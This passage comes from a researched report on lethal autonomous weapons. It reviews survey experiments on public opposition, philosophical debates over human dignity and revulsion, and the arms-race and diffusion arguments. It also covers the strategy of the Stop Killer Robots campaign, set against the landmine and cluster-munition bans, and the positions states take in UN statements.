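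Someone who accepts the weapon after a 10 per cent improvement in civilian protection has an objection that better technology could resolve. Chan and Kurtis call people who reject every offer on every dimension "never-switchers". The number of never-switchers would be the best available estimate of how many Americans hold the kind of objection made in the dignity argument. It would be too high if some people refused because they did not believe the figures, as some participants in the 2022 experiment probably did. Repeated offers can also make people stubborn, since accepting at 40 per cent after refusing at 30 may feel like giving in.

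Participants in the trial also report how far they agree with eight moral concerns, including accountability, human dignity and the risk of escalation. If never-switchers differ from other people mainly on dignity, that would be much better evidence that the dignity argument matters than a high score on a questionnaire.

To test whether participants hold their opinions strongly enough to act on them, the researchers set aside $100 for an organisation opposed to AI in the relevant field, which for weapons is Stop Killer Robots. Participants can cancel the donation, halve it, leave it alone, raise it by half or double it. Leaving it alone earns a bonus of 75 cents, changing it by $50 earns 50 cents, and cancelling or doubling it earns nothing, so an opponent of the weapons has to give up money to increase the donation. The sacrifice is tiny because the researchers will carry out the choice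 of only one randomly selected participant. With 1,500 people taking part, doubling the donation costs each of them an average of a twentieth of a cent.

### Public revulsion as a reason for restraint

While these studies treat public aversion as something to measure and perhaps overcome, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave it moral weight of its own. *Robots and Respect* (2016) starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war one must treat enemies as persons, which requires some relationship between killer and killed. An autonomous weapon seems to break that relationship, because nobody decides whether a particular person should die. But Sparrow conceded that the weapon can be seen as a tool of the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile does not know whom it will kill either, and few people think cruise missiles are wrong in themselves.

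Sparrow therefore turned to convention, arguing that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on what a society regards as respectful. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt, even though it causes no suffering, and societies differ over which acts count as mutilation. Sparrow argued that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill shows profound disrespect for human life. If so, using one does show disrespect, and the feeling is strong enough to justify working for a treaty.

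In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022), the philosopher Richard Dean doubted that revulsion is as widespread as Sparrow assumed. He objected that Carpenter's 2013 poll, which Sparrow had cited, did not ask people for their reasons. The poll did ask, but only some of the answers were about morality. From the Ipsos figures, Dean estimated that perhaps 40 per cent of all respondents felt some moral unease. A later result from the Prague researchers' survey weakens Sparrow's argument more. Most Americans surveyed saw no difference in human dignity between the two drones, although many thought killing by computer program less ethical.

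Dean then granted the revulsion for the sake of argument and asked how much it should count. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, in a 2016 reply to Sparrow, had held that public attitudes should carry weight only if sound moral reasons support them. Dean thought this too strict. He imagined a nation that believes copper contaminates the soul and begs its enemy not to use copper bullets. If other bullets worked equally well, Dean argued, the enemy would have some reason to comply, even if the belief were superstition. He contrasted this with a nation that begs its enemy not to send soldiers of another race, a request that deserves no weight because it is racist.

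But the reason to avoid copper is weak. If copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, Dean wrote, the prohibition "falls away easily". Respect for people's conventions derives from a deeper respect for people themselves, which also requires saving their lives. This is the main objection to Sparrow's argument. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, states would have a stronger reason to use them than public revulsion gave them not to. Jenkins and Purves went further, suggesting that choosing the weapon that spares more civilians would itself be consistent with respect.

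Dean's examples make conventions look weaker than they sometimes are. Most people would condemn an army that mutilated corpses, even if doing so frightened the enemy into an early surrender. Revulsion at machines that kill might be that deep, or it might be no deeper than a dislike of copper. Dean allows that conventions may sometimes prevail, but he gives no way to tell which ones should.

In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus responded in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics, since people are disgusted by some harmless things and not by some wicked ones. He added that even if something is repugnant, it does not follow that the law should ban it. He still considered the weapons problematic because their behaviour is hard to predict.

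Sparrow admitted in an endnote that his argument could stop applying. If the campaign for a ban fails and armies adopt the weapons, people may get used to them, as they did to artillery and submarines, and using them would no longer express disrespect. The argument is therefore strongest before the weapons become common. It also applies only while people find killing by machine disrespectful in itself. Horowitz and Maxey found that some people's objection depends on civilian deaths. These people may oppose the weapons just as strongly today, but their opposition is not evidence of the convention that Sparrow's argument needs.

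## Arms races and foreign threats as arguments

Fear that rivals will build autonomous weapons may give a government a stronger reason to build them than revulsion gives it to refrain. Campaigners who use the proliferation argument rely on the same fear when they warn that once one army has the weapons, others will want them too. People who accept that warning can conclude that states should agree on limits, or that their own state should build the weapons first.

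### One premise, two conclusions

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to build autonomous weapons. If both build them, both spend a great deal, neither gains an advantage, and a crisis between them may turn into a war more quickly. Both would be better off if neither built them, which is the case for a treaty. But neither wants to be the only one without them, so a state that expects its rival to build them has a reason to do the same. Whether a government concludes that it should seek a treaty or build the weapons depends largely on whether it thinks its rival would keep an agreement.

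It also depends on what the government wants most. If it wants to be the only state with the weapons, it will build them no matter what the rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty then holds only if states can detect and punish cheating. If the government would rather nobody had the weapons, it will hold back as long as it trusts the rival to do the same. In this case, called a stag hunt, a credible promise may be enough.

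In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, promised that his country would not let a machine decide by itself to kill. He added that this restraint might not last if an authoritarian rival acted differently, according to Frank Sauer's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016).

### The 2015 open letter

AI researchers brought the arms race argument to a wide public on 28 July 2015, when Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped organise the letter. According to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed it by January 2016.

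The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) mentioned that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the owner but make it easier to go to war. It set such considerations aside and called the key question whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. If any major military power pushed ahead, the letter argued, a race would be "virtually inevitable", and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no expensive or rare raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. Terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing would then get them on the black market. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

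The letter does not mention dignity or who would be responsible for unlawful deaths. It does raise a concern from within the AI profession, that AI weapons could provoke a public backlash against AI and deprive society of the technology's benefits.

A defence minister could accept the signatories' forecast and reject their conclusion. If a race becomes inevitable once one power pushes ahead, and some power probably will, the safest course may be to start early. The signatories could answer that the race had not yet begun and that states could still prevent it. That answer has become harder to give because armed forces and defence companies have already begun to deploy a new generation of AI-guided weapons, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024).

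Campaigners still use the arms race argument but have not always put it first. Human Rights Watch (2022) began its case for a treaty with human dignity, the law of war and accountability, before warning of an arms race and of the weapons spreading to "actors with little regard for international law".

### Diffusion and what a treaty could control

Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, belongs to a group that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He shares the letter's worry about spread, but thinks "proliferation" is the wrong word for it. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), he explained that the word suggests spread from one or a few sources, as with nuclear weapons. He prefers "diffusion" because the hardware and software for autonomous weapons come from many places at once and are often sold commercially.

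Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by watching the few facilities that make the material for them. Governments enforcing a treaty on autonomous weapons would have no such small set of facilities to watch, because a drone company, a university laboratory and an arms manufacturer may all be working on navigation and image recognition that would also help a weapon find its targets. The letter's forecast was alarming because the weapons would be cheap, but their low cost also makes it doubtful that a ban would keep them from terrorists.

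Capping the number of autonomous weapons would not work either. Older arms control treaties defined a kind of missile or tank and limited how many each side could have. But almost any weapon can have autonomous functions, Sauer pointed out, and nobody can tell by looking at it how much it depends on a human operator. He had written in 2016 that making a weapon fully autonomous might only require flipping a software switch. He therefore wants a treaty that obliges armies to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, whatever equipment they use.

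A treaty governing what armies do with autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. That might not bother a government that trusts its rivals, but one that sees itself in a prisoner's dilemma would get little reassurance from a rule its rival could break by changing software.

Sauer's best reply is that human control also serves the army that keeps it. Two opposing autonomous systems could react to each other faster than people could intervene, much as trading algorithms have done, causing sudden and costly swings on stock markets. Nobody could test the combination of systems in advance. Armies also worry that a malfunctioning weapon could fire on their own side very quickly. These dangers give a state some reason for restraint even if its rival cheats. But the dangers have to outweigh the weapons' military value, which Sauer considers exceptionally high.

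*Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues more pessimistically that major powers do not usually give up militarily important technologies they cannot replace. On this view, it is more realistic for them to keep the weapons and stop others from getting them. Sauer's point about diffusion counts against that plan too, because a few powers cannot stop others from getting technology that many companies sell.

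### When people hear that rivals are building the weapons

Americans become more favourable to autonomous weapons when pollsters raise the possibility that other countries will have them, as Horowitz found in his 2015 experiments. Vigers and Lall report that in the 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 adults, support for American development rose from 39 to 53 per cent when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed the weapons first, while opposition fell from 48 to 32 per cent. Strong support rose by 13 points to a quarter, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

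Because the share of undecided people barely changed, most of the new supporters must have been opponents before. In Horowitz's experiment, by contrast, the arguments for the weapons seem to have persuaded mainly people who were unsure. The foreign threat may therefore persuade people whom other military arguments do not. But Gallup did not randomly assign people to hear about other nations, and a follow-up question that adds a new circumstance can prompt people to reconsider, so the poll may exaggerate the effect.

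*AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 preprint based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, reports an experiment in which some respondents learned that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This information raised support for the weapons, whether the countries were rivals or allies, but did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Support for the weapons was also higher among people who thought other countries were competing with the United States, who favoured AI in general, or who approved of military strength and American dominance.

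The researchers conclude that concern for security can override opposition to weapons people consider taboo. That doesn't fully explain the result for allies, because British or French autonomous weapons don't threaten Americans. People may have taken the allies' decision as a sign that the weapons were acceptable, or concluded that it was too late to stop them. If so, some of the effect that looks like fear is a judgement about what respectable countries do, and campaigners could try to use the same tendency by publicising the countries that refuse the weapons.

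The lack of an effect on cooperation matters as much to campaigners because it suggests that governments can gain support for the weapons by pointing to rivals without losing support for a treaty. The evidence is moderately strong. Even with only two equal groups, the researchers could have missed a shift of about four percentage points, and with more groups they could have missed a larger one.

### Warnings about the race itself

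Respondents in the preprint's experiment learned that other countries were building the weapons, but the 2015 signatories wanted people to fear the race. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested something closer to that in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published in 2019. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. It is a chapter of their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then part of the University of Oxford.

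All participants read that an "AI arms race" was beginning in which the United States and China were investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. The control group read nothing more. Another group also read that the United States should stay ahead, with a quotation from a security official's leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The two remaining groups also read that the race could lead to catastrophic accidents, including rapid escalation with nuclear weapons. One warning ended with Elon Musk calling competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three". The other ended with Stephen Hawking saying that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" but could also do good if people managed it properly.

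Respondents then judged whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The percentages come from GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*.

| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
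| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks (Musk) | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| War risks and common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the warning with Musk's quotation had a statistically significant effect, and only on investment. The chapter reports a 27 per cent fall in agreement, which appears to be the drop in the average answer on a scale from −2 to 2, from about 0.6 in the control group to a little over 0.4 among people who read the warning. The share who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. GovAI's *Executive summary* more cautiously describes the effect as a slight decrease.

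Even that result may be due to chance. If no message worked, a difference of this size would arise roughly once in 50 comparisons, and Zhang and Dafoe made six, one for each pairing of message and statement. The chance of at least one difference this large was therefore about one in ten. It is also odd that the Hawking version showed no effect, since it contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents. Perhaps his hopeful ending offset the warning, or perhaps neither version had much effect.

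The message about staying ahead of China also failed, which seems to conflict with later evidence that rivals' weapons increase support. But Zhang and Dafoe told everyone, including the control group, that China was investing billions, and varied what a prominent person concluded from it. Gallup and the preprint's researchers instead varied what people were told about rivals. News about what a rival is doing may change opinion more easily than advice about how to respond. The surveys also asked about different technologies, and many people who would pay for better military intelligence software might refuse to pay for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

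### Supporting a treaty and the weapons at once

Zhang and Dafoe's respondents did not treat investing and cooperating as opposites. People who agreed with one statement were about as likely as anyone else to agree with the other (correlation −0.05). GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives a correlation of −0.12 for people who had read Musk's warning, which is still very weak. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing messages that argue more military investment would make cooperation with China less likely.

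In the summer of 2025, University of Maryland researchers briefed 1,202 Americans on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, then gave them arguments for and against it. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against convincing, including the argument that American restraint could give enemies an advantage. Between 74 and 81 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing, including the risk of the weapons getting out of control. After hearing both sides, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for the treaty, down from 81 per cent in 2024.

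Every respondent read every argument, so the survey cannot show how much any single argument changed people's minds. It does show that most Americans can take the foreign threat seriously and still want a treaty. This is consistent with the Gallup result, because someone may think that a world without autonomous weapons would be best and that the United States should have them if its enemies do.

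The treaty in the Maryland survey was also unusually reassuring. In the 2024 version, described in Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, a UN agency would inspect members' weapons and members would press other countries to join, so people who worry about cheating could support it without trusting China or Russia. Sauer argues that inspectors can't tell whether a weapon is operating autonomously. If so, support for a treaty that states could agree on might be lower. Americans were not optimistic about an agreement in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe's respondents put the chance that the United States and China could cooperate on a ban at 43 per cent on average.

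### Warnings about terrorists and small states

The 2015 letter also forecast that autonomous weapons would reach terrorists and warlords, but no published experiment seems to have tested this as an argument on its own. Terrorists appear in the experiments as targets, like Boko Haram in the 2022 American study, not as owners of autonomous weapons. The experiments also omit small states that might acquire the weapons.

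Zhang and Dafoe's survey came closest to testing this kind of argument. They told 757 people that autonomous weapons could reduce the use of human soldiers, but that some feared mass violence because the weapons were cheap and terrorists and other groups "could readily deploy" them. Afterwards, 58 per cent said it was very important for governments and technology companies to manage the problem carefully, and another 20 per cent said it was somewhat important. But everyone who answered these questions had read the warning, so the survey cannot show whether it affected their answers.

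The same people saw less danger to Americans than to people around the world. On average they put the chance that autonomous weapons would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years at 55 per cent, the lowest figure for any of the 13 AI problems in the survey. For people around the world it was 62 per cent. A warning about terrorists might make the danger to Americans seem more likely, because an attack at home is easier to imagine than a war between robot armies.

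Warning about terrorists might also avoid the main weakness of the arms race argument. An American who fears Chinese autonomous weapons may want American ones to deter China, but they would do little to deter a terrorist with a modified commercial drone. But people may see that terrorists don't obey treaties and want better defences instead of a treaty, and some of those defences would be autonomous. Researchers could warn one group about terrorists and another about a rival army, then ask both whether their country should develop autonomous weapons and whether it should seek a treaty.

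## The campaign's choice between civilian protection and human dignity

Campaigners can avoid the difficulties of the arms race argument by talking about the people autonomous weapons would kill. They then have to choose whether to emphasize the danger to civilians, as earlier campaigners did with landmines and cluster munitions, or the principle that a machine should never decide to kill anyone, including a soldier.

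### Landmines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel landmine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, and it may do so years after a war has ended. Even so, until the 1990s most governments considered mines lawful, useful and mainly defensive weapons. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe how campaigners changed that view.

The first appeals for a ban on landmines came from three small organisations with experience in the field, including Physicians for Human Rights. In 1992 Human Rights Watch helped to launch the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which soon had more than a thousand member organisations. Campaigners used figures from field hospitals to show how many people mines injured, which few outsiders had known, and published photographs of people who had lost limbs. They added up the cost of clearing mines and caring for survivors.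 Because armies had long called mines indispensable, campaigners also cited studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. All this supported the simple legal claim that mines are indiscriminate because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims, although Rosert and Sauer note that some data contradicted this.

At a review conference in 1995 and 1996, the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. They distinguished "smart" mines, which switch themselves off after a time, from "dumb" ones, which don't. Canada then started talks outside the UN. Only governments that supported a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could decide a question if they failed to agree. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part but tried to weaken the text.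 The remaining governments agreed on a treaty after 14 months and signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Rosert and Sauer judge that by 2020 it had almost ended the production, use and sale of anti-personnel mines, and that even states outside the treaty largely complied.

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and kill people later. Campaigners therefore argued that they were effectively landmines, and the disgust people had learned to feel about mines spread to cluster munitions. States in the CCW again failed to agree on a ban, so Norway invited sympathetic governments to Oslo, and in 2008 they concluded a treaty.

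### How the new campaign took over the civilian argument

RTTNews' *Global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Launched* reported in 2013 that several of the organisations behind the campaign had been central to the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Their message about protecting civilians had already worked twice, and it seemed to fit autonomous weapons. A landmine is itself a crude autonomous weapon, and the complaint that it can't recognise a civilian is easy to apply to a robot.

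Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) traces the civilian-protection argument through the campaign's early years. When Human Rights Watch began working on the subject in 2011, it mainly asked whether the weapons were "inherently indiscriminate". Article 36, a group that works to protect civilians from weapons, strengthened this emphasis when it joined. In its 2012 report, Human Rights Watch called the requirement of distinction "arguably the bedrock principle" of the law of war. The campaign also listed other dangers, but in 2019 its main warning was still that machines lacked the judgement to tell civilians from combatants and would make "tragic mistakes".

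Christof Heyns raised the dignity objection at the UN as early as 2013, and Human Rights Watch also used it. Rosert and Sauer complained that it tended to get lost. In 2018 the GGE drew up ten possible guiding principles for its work, of which five were legal and none mentioned human dignity.

### The case for putting dignity first

Rosert and Sauer agreed with the campaign that existing and foreseeable machines cannot reliably recognise civilians, but they worried about what argument the campaign would have left if that changed. They thought it unlikely but possible that engineers would one day build machines with something like a commander's common sense. Defenders of the weapons were already using that possibility to draw campaigners into hypothetical arguments about law and technology. An objection to delegating killing to machines at all would still apply however much the technology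 improved.

The landmine campaign won a total ban even though smart mines, which switch themselves off after a set time, offered a technological fix. This doesn't show that Rosert and Sauer were too worried about such fixes, because a smart mine still can't tell who steps on it while it is active, which was the main complaint against mines. Software that reliably recognised civilians would remove that complaint against autonomous weapons.

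Rosert and Sauer objected on moral grounds to campaigning only on civilian protection, because it gives no reason to oppose autonomous weapons that kill combatants and suggests that such killing is acceptable. They argued that combatants have dignity too, and that anyone an autonomous weapon kills becomes a mere data point. They did not try to define dignity fully, but held that respecting it requires at least that humans make every decision to kill on the battlefield.

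If the only problem is danger to civilians, governments can solve it by using autonomous weapons where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas or in zones that an army has marked out in advance. The campaign could then end up with restrictions on where armies use the weapons but no general rule about human control.

The third reason was that Rosert and Sauer expected dignity to "gain traction" because most people's reaction to the weapons is visceral and has little to do with law. They cited polls in which majorities opposed the weapons, including Carpenter's, the Ipsos surveys and a 2018 YouGov poll of Germans.

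Rosert and Sauer also answered three objections. One was that they had set up a false choice between morality and law, since campaigners can use the Martens Clause to bring moral outrage into the law. They approved of using the clause but pointed out that lawyers dispute its meaning. An argument that relies on it becomes another legal dispute, whereas people can understand the moral point directly.

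Another objection to the dignity argument is that the victim dies whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Rosert and Sauer replied that the difference matters to the victim, because a death that no person decided on is arbitrary and meaningless. They thought it matters even more to the society that does the killing, because if no soldier carries the burden of having killed, citizens may stop caring about the people who die in their name.

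The reply about the victim runs into the problem Sparrow had admitted with cruise missiles. The reply about society avoids that problem, but it is a prediction about consequences. Rosert and Sauer say that modern warfare already detaches democratic societies from the fighting, so autonomous weapons would make an existing problem worse. The size of that effect is an empirical question, and a critic could argue that enough lives saved would outweigh it. This part of the dignity argument is therefore less immune to consequentialist challenge than Rosert and Sauer hoped.

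The last objection is that the CCW belongs to the law of war, in which dignity is not a central concept. Rosert and Sauer conceded this about the CCW but noted that governments also discuss the weapons elsewhere, such as in the UN General Assembly, where dignity is a familiar idea. They thought the talks might leave the CCW, as those on landmines had, and wanted campaigners to be ready for that.

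### Sharkey's case for using several arguments

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, examined the dignity argument in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), shortly before Rosert and Sauer made their proposal, which quotes her. She wants a ban and believes that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, but she advised campaigners not to rely on that argument.

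One reason is that people mean different things by "dignity". Some mean a worth that every human being has and cannot lose, and others mean a standing that humiliation can take away. It can be a right in itself or the reason people have rights. Philosophers also disagree about whether it belongs only to individuals or also to humanity as a whole, which matters here because some campaigners say delegating killing to machines degrades everyone.

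Sharkey gives an example of the resulting confusion. After scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company's laboratory, KAIST's president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. It is unclear what else the promise excludes. It might cover all military research, or only research on weapons that break the law of war.

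Rosert and Sauer replied that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, yet the law of war depends on them. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfect definition, but lawyers have spent decades narrowing those terms. For example, the ICRC has published three tests for deciding when a civilian has joined the fighting and may be attacked: the person's act must do enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. Nothing comparable exists for dignity in the choice of weapons, although governments could develop it if they adopted the term.

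Sharkey's other reason is that autonomous weapons are not alone in violating dignity. On some accounts all war violates it, and on others so does any weapon that causes extreme suffering, which would include chemical and nuclear weapons and perhaps the remotely controlled missiles that keep people on the ground in constant fear. She recognises that the version Rosert and Sauer defend, which objects to killing by machines that cannot value a life, singles out autonomous weapons. But a campaigner who says only "dignity" may lead listeners to think of another version and ask why a missile is any better.

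She advised combining arguments about what the machines can do, what only humans should decide, and the effects on war and peace. She found the first kind the most convincing. She argued that machines cannot follow rules for recognising civilians because no complete set of such rules exists, and she saw no good reason to expect that engineers could give machines the moral understanding that humans use instead.

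The disagreement with Rosert and Sauer is partly about this forecast. If Sharkey is right, the accuracy argument will stay valid, but it could still stop persuading people. An army might show that its weapon hit fewer civilians than its soldiers did in a thousand trials, and the public might not care that the weapon understood nothing. Figures that did not measure understanding changed many people's choice in the 2022 drone experiment.

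### What the earlier campaigns had that this one lacks

Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, looking at how campaigners described the problem, whom they recruited, and which forum they worked in. The three campaigns were similar in whom they recruited. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 160 member organisations in 66 countries by May 2020 and the support of the UN Secretary-General.

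Describing the problem with autonomous weapons was much harder. Anybody can picture "mines maim civilians" or "blinding is cruel." Autonomous weapons had produced no photographs of victims, and they will never cause a characteristic injury, because they kill with the same bullets and explosives as other weapons. They do not form a clear category either. The name "killer robots" sounded like science fiction, which helped governments call the talks premature.

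The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for an argument on behalf of soldiers. It rested on the rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects combatants, and the ICRC won governments over largely by explaining the medical facts at four expert meetings. The United States moved from opposing a ban to leading support for it. The argument had the advantage, however, that blindness is an injury people already know and dread.

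The comparison led to three recommendations:

- On substance, campaigners should move from the danger to civilians to the violation of dignity.
- On the design of the rule, they should ask for a duty to keep meaningful human control, as Sauer did again in 2021.
- On the forum, they should stay in the CCW and press for majority voting, since consensus is a tradition there and the convention does not strictly require it.

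The advice on design fits the evidence best. The campaign was already moving that way in 2019, when it included a duty of human control in its proposals for a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020) kept a pre-emptive ban as the goal but let campaigners also describe it positively, as keeping meaningful human control.

Rosert and Sauer had partly changed their minds about the forum, since a year earlier they had wanted campaigners to prepare for leaving the CCW. They now thought the time was wrong because only 30 parties supported a ban and no state had taken the lead as Canada and Norway had. Only 25 states had backed a declaration on cluster munitions when Norway invited governments to Oslo, but they included several European middle powers, so the number alone was not the obstacle. States that benefit from consensus can be expected to oppose the proposal for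 majority voting, and the parties still worked by consensus in November 2026.

The comparison gives the least support to the case for dignity. Neither of the earlier campaigns led with dignity, so their success can't show that it works. The comparison does suggest that the civilian argument suits autonomous weapons less well than it suited mines. Rosert and Sauer also say that an effective message should be simple, concrete and emotional, and dignity, though perhaps emotional, is hardly concrete. They chose two successful campaigns and no failed one, so they could not tell which features had made the difference, as they partly acknowledge.

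### What the campaign puts first in 2025 and 2026

The campaign now puts dignity first when it describes itself. In the new mission statement in its *Annual Report 2025*, Stop Killer Robots seeks to counter "threats to humanity and human dignity" through a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons. The statement does not mention civilians. The campaign's speaker opened with the same words when she addressed the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 (Stop Killer Robots 2025).

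Dignity is an abstract idea, so the campaign has added a more specific one, digital dehumanisation. Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* defines this as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. Applying the idea to weapons, the campaign writes that killer robots would process people rather than see them. In a 2026 comment on an international meeting about military AI, it called any weapon that "reduces a person to a data point for killing" unacceptable. That phrase is close to Rosert and Sauer's 2019 wording.

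But the campaign applies the idea far more widely than they did. Stop Killer Robots' *Emerging tech and AI* connects the weapons to targeted advertising, smart homes and police robot dogs. In the annual report, its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without consent and can end with an algorithm picking a target. The campaign has also widened its work on autonomous weapons to include AI systems that suggest targets to human officers.

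This changes how the campaign can respond to Sharkey's point that other technologies violate dignity too. Rosert and Sauer needed autonomous weapons to be a special case. The campaign can agree with Sharkey and treat the weapons as the worst example of a problem people already face in daily life. That may bring in supporters who worry about surveillance or unfair algorithms but have never thought about war. But it also makes it harder to explain why the weapons need their own treaty, and a government could promise better data protection without giving up any weapons.

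The campaign still talks about civilians. Van Rooijen's message in the same report begins with the "significant harm to civilians" that she says the lack of rules is already causing in current wars. Rosert and Sauer noted in 2020 that campaigners had no victims or photographs to point to. If van Rooijen is right, they will soon have both, and the argument from civilian protection may become easier to make just as the campaign has given it less prominence.

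Campaigners' arguments also depend on where they are speaking. At the Geneva talks in March 2025 they complained that the draft text left out ethical and human rights considerations. In August and September 2026 they commented on the draft paragraph by paragraph, and the titles of their statements in Stop Killer Robots' *Research and resources* refer to "Human Control" and "Characterisation". Other organisations make different choices. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (June 2026), which covers military AI in general, opened with the risks to accountability and of breaking international law.

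The campaign's new emphasis matches Rosert and Sauer's advice, but this doesn't show that they caused the change. Sauer belonged to one of the campaign's founding groups, so similar ideas were probably circulating among its members anyway.

### Whether dignity has gained traction

The polls Rosert and Sauer cited show that many people oppose autonomous weapons, but not that dignity is the reason. A visceral reaction can be fear of a malfunction or of a tyrant with a robot army, and people mentioned both when Carpenter let them explain their views. Sharkey also thought the word "dignity" would provoke a strong reaction and serve as a rallying cry, but she did not test this.

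The Prague researchers' follow-up survey seems to count against the prediction, since 71 per cent of the Americans surveyed saw no difference in human dignity between the two drones. But the question used only the abstract word "dignity", and respondents read no argument about people becoming data points. Many did think killing by a program was less ethical, so a better-worded message might appeal to that moral reaction.

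Rosert and Sauer also expected opposition based on civilian deaths to fade as the weapons improved, and opposition based on dignity to last. A single question can't test this. The 2022 experiment fits the prediction about civilian deaths, since most people accepted the autonomous drone once it was safer for civilians. To test the prediction about dignity, researchers could give one group the campaign's text about digital dehumanisation and another a text about civilian deaths, then tell both that the weapons have become safer for civilians than human soldiers. If Rosert and Sauer are right, opposition should fall less in the first group.

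Even if the dignity argument had little effect on the public, it might affect other people differently. Sharkey expected politicians to respond most to warnings about global instability, lawyers and philosophers to the need for human judgement, and AI researchers to the limits of the technology. If so, a message about dignity could fail to persuade survey respondents who choose between drones but still matter to the officials and lawyers who draft a treaty.

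## Which arguments states use in their UN statements

Governments have stated their views on autonomous weapons since May 2013, when the UN Human Rights Council first took up the subject. Their statements show which arguments each government makes in public, but not necessarily its actual reasons.

### What 97 countries had said by 2020

*Stopping Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) summarised the stated views of 97 countries, drawing on speeches at the Human Rights Council, the General Assembly and eight CCW meetings. Mary Wareham, who wrote the review, also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She counted 30 countries that had called for a ban. Pakistan was the first, in 2013, and Ecuador and Egypt followed in 2014.

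The review describes governments' concerns as ethical, legal, operational, moral and technological, along with fears of proliferation, but doesn't count how often each comes up. Sorting the entries for the 30 countries by argument gives these rough totals. Some countries are counted in several rows.

| Argument | Countries (of 30) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines should not decide over life and death | 13 | Chile: "unacceptable for a machine to decide who lives and who dies" |
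| The weapons will spread, start arms races or make war easier | About 12 | Iraq: "an arms race which could have catastrophic results" |
| The weapons would break, or might break, the law of war | 8 | Namibia: "totally incompatible with international humanitarian law" |
| Nobody would be accountable | 2 | Brazil: "uncertainties surrounding the accountability for killings" |

In the review, the moral objection and the fear of arms races and easier wars appear about equally often. Accountability hardly appears, although about half of the opponents in the Ipsos polls chose it as a concern. The review may overstate how much governments relied on the moral argument, because each entry is only a paragraph long and a line about machines deciding who lives is more quotable than a discussion of proportionality.

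None of the 97 entries contains the word "dignity". Even the Holy See, which gave the CCW ten pages of ethical objections in 2015, is described there as warning of the "dehumanization of warfare". The quoted diplomats objected to a machine making the decision, much as some Americans did when they explained their choice of drone in the 2022 experiment.

Governments outside the group of 30 also made the moral objection, though it was more common among the 30 than among the other 67 countries. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cambodia and Botswana all said that machines should not make such decisions, and none of them had called for a ban. In April 2019 the French defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France "refuses to entrust the decision of life or death to a machine", but she rejected a ban.

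Joint statements are an even weaker guide. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 125 mostly developing countries, has called several times since 2018 for a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. India belongs to the movement, but in 2021 it joined Russia and the United States in arguing that existing law was sufficient, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). A government can easily agree to a group's text and still say something different in its own name.

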